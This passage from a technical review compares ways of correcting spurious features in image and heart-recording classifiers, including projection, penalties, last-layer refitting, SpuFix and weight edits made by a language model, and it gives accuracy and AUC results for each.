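Delzer and Bender mainly blame the scarcity of conflicting images, since eight images can give a poor estimate of the direction, particularly when the feature is as complex as gender. The choice of layer also matters. For Squares, the best position was right after the first convolutional layer. On Blond, projecting there was the worst choice in the symmetric version but helped slightly in the asymmetric one. With so few validation images, the developer can't reliably find the best layer.

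The other methods also had problems. Refitting only the last layer may act too late in the network to correct for a simple feature such as background brightness, which earlier layers separate better. On Squares, group reweighting improved accuracy on the rare groups partly at the expense of the common ones, whose accuracy projection left intact. On asymmetric Camelyon17, neither the penalty nor the counterfactual images raised average accuracy. Delzer and Bender couldn't explain why the counterfactual images failed, because judging them takes expertise in pathology.

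### Results with automatically found labels

Developers rarely have labels for a spurious feature they have just noticed. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which makes a heatmap for each image showing what drove the prediction and then groups similar heatmaps. Clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers marked the clusters by hand on a plot. In four of the nine cases, including both versions of Blond, they found no usable labels.

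| Data set | Uncorrected | Last-layer refit | Group reweighting | Projection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
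| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

The counterfactual method doesn't use these labels, so its results stay the same.

Projection again raised average accuracy in every case, by 1.1 to 25.0 points. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, one group's accuracy fell to 32.2%, whereas every group had been at least 42.1% accurate before projection. Only 65% to 71% of the automatic labels for healthy tissue in this data set were correct.

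Wrong labels can't explain all the changes. On asymmetric Squares, at least 98% of the labels in every group were correct, yet projection's worst-group accuracy fell from 63.0% to 32.2%. Delzer and Bender attribute the drop to the unreliable choice of settings. The penalty's results varied even more. On symmetric Squares, its average rose by seven points with labels almost identical to the true ones, and on Follicles it made the network worse than no correction. On symmetric Smiling, one of the 20 penalized models with the best validation scores would have nearly matched the result with true labels, but a poor one was chosen because it scored higher on the validation images.

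### Ovarian follicles

The follicle images are the only set in which nobody strengthened the correlation for the experiment. A follicle is a sac that holds an immature egg. A primordial follicle has a single ring of cells around the egg, and a growing one has extra cells or more rings. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion for the diagnosis. In the 1,507 images, 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large. Classifying by size alone would be right 82% of the time. The uncorrected network did only slightly better, classifying 84.5% of the test images correctly.

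Projection gained 4.1 points on average here, the least of the five methods. Delzer and Bender attribute much of the shortfall to model selection. A classifier-based direction did best on the validation images, but a pattern-based direction with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1% instead of 76.6%. Biology may also contribute, because a follicle grows as it adds cells. Its size therefore probably correlates with the core feature even within one class, so estimating the direction from a single class would not separate the two.

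The last-layer refit did far better here than on most other datasets. The smallest group had 93 training images instead of eight, which allowed a balanced set of 372 images. The network misclassified 18.4% of those images before the refit, so the refit could still learn from them.

The differences between methods are uncertain because the test groups are small. All the worst-group accuracies for follicles are consistent with groups of 24 or 27 images. One more correct image in such a group raises the four-group average by about a point, so projection's gain amounts to about four more correct images.

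### The cost on clean images

In the experiments with computer-inserted artifacts, Pahde and colleagues measured how much the penalty and projection in a frozen model each lower accuracy on clean images, which averages over groups do not show. Across ResNet50 and VGG16 and three kinds of medical image, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 points, against 5 to 43 for ungated projection. The penalty also gave higher accuracy on images with the artifact in all six cases, for example 76% against 59% for ResNet50 on skin lesions. Some of this advantage probably comes from retraining, since a frozen model can't learn a replacement for the shortcut.

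Gated projection also kept clean accuracy nearly intact in these tests, so the penalty outperforms it mainly on images with the artifact. The penalty is harder to tune. The best λ ranged from 10 for a vision transformer to 5 × 10¹² for a ResNet50 on chest X-rays. Setting λ too high damages core features, and setting it too low has no effect.

On heart recordings with added noise, the false-diagnosis rate was 9% with the penalty and 2% with projection, and neither method lowered clean accuracy. On skin images with the artifact, the penalty helped the vision transformer as little as projection did. An older method that penalizes sensitivity to the artifact's pixels raised accuracy on these images from 27% to 59% but lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 77%. It needs a mask showing where the artifact is in each image.

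### Corrections that cost almost nothing

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes SpuFix, an early correction that takes little work, for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The method breaks activations into their main directions of variation, and people pick out the directions that show a spurious feature for a particular class. SpuFix then caps each of those directions' contributions to the class score at zero. If an object's shape adds 3 to its class score and the background adds 2, the corrected score counts only the 3. If the background instead subtracts 1, SpuFix leaves the score at 2.

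Neuhaus and colleagues used mean AUC to measure how well a model tells real members of a class from images that show only the spurious feature. Correcting a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs raised its mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 without retraining, and lowered its test accuracy by 0.6%. Some of the lost accuracy had depended on spurious features. In classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often missing from the cropped test image, so the original model could recognize the class only from the object's surroundings. For leading models of the time, the correction changed accuracy by at most 0.1%.

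More recently, *Mixed Signals* (Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza, 2026) tested whether a language model could correct a network by editing its weights. The network reads heart recordings and has about 941,000 weights. Medical staff sometimes swap the electrodes on a patient's two arms, which inverts one of the twelve signals and exchanges others. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 what the swap does and let it edit the network without gradient training. On swapped recordings, the AUC averaged over five diagnostic categories rose from 0.766 to 0.870, and the share of normal recordings that the network called abnormal fell from 99% to 21%. On correct recordings, the AUC went from 0.9169 to 0.9167, and the output changed for 0.9% of them.

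The edit still scored below the 0.882 of a textbook check that detects and reverses the swap. Two other language models barely improved the network, and each result comes from a single run. A swapped electrode is also a recording fault, not a shortcut the network had learned to use, so there was no shortcut-inflated accuracy to lose.

Varam and colleagues tested shortcuts separately, by planting a recording artifact in 98% of the heart-attack recordings and 2% of the others. Without being told the cause, Claude found all three artifacts they tried. Before Claude's edits, adding or removing the artifact flipped 75% to 91% of the heart-attack predictions. Afterwards, it flipped at most 2%. On new recordings where the artifact was random, the AUC for heart attacks rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.84–0.86. The best conventional retraining had an AUC 0.007 to 0.029 higher, although some of those methods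 require knowing the cause.

### What separates small losses from large ones

| Correction | Ordinary inputs it affects | Loss on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Projection in a frozen VGG16, skin lesions | All | 43 points of accuracy |
| Penalty in VGG16, skin lesions | All, through retraining | 3 points of accuracy |
| Projection, heart recordings with added noise | All | None measured |
| SpuFix on leading ImageNet models | Those where a spurious direction raises the score of its class | At most 0.1% of accuracy |
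| Rewritten weights, swapped electrodes | 0.9% changed output | 0.0002 of AUC |

The last two corrections reduce accuracy only slightly, largely because they do not act on most ordinary inputs. They resemble a gated projection in this way, although neither has a separate detector. The noise experiment shows that a correction can also be harmless when it acts on every input. Constant noise in one signal looks nothing like a heartbeat, so the network probably encodes the two along nearly separate directions. Gender and blond hair, or the size and maturity of a follicle, are much harder to separate.

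Averaging also makes some losses look small. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, so a 0.1% drop in accuracy could be a trivial loss spread over many classes or the complete loss of one class. Similarly, an AUC averaged over five diagnoses can hide a larger change in one of them. Developers should break these figures down by class before comparing them with projection's.

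Projection is worth trying first because it takes minutes and the developer can calculate its effect on clean images in advance. If the effect is small, there is little reason to retrain. Otherwise, the next step should depend on the number of conflicting images. With around a hundred per group, refitting the last layer takes little compute and did well on the follicles. With only eight, the penalty and counterfactual images gave better results on average, but the penalty is risky if the developer has to choose its settings with two validation images. It would then be safer to fix most settings beforehand, for example by using a pattern-based direction and one or two layers, than to search for the best combination. Delzer and Bender think that having fewer settings to tune probably made group reweighting more consistent.
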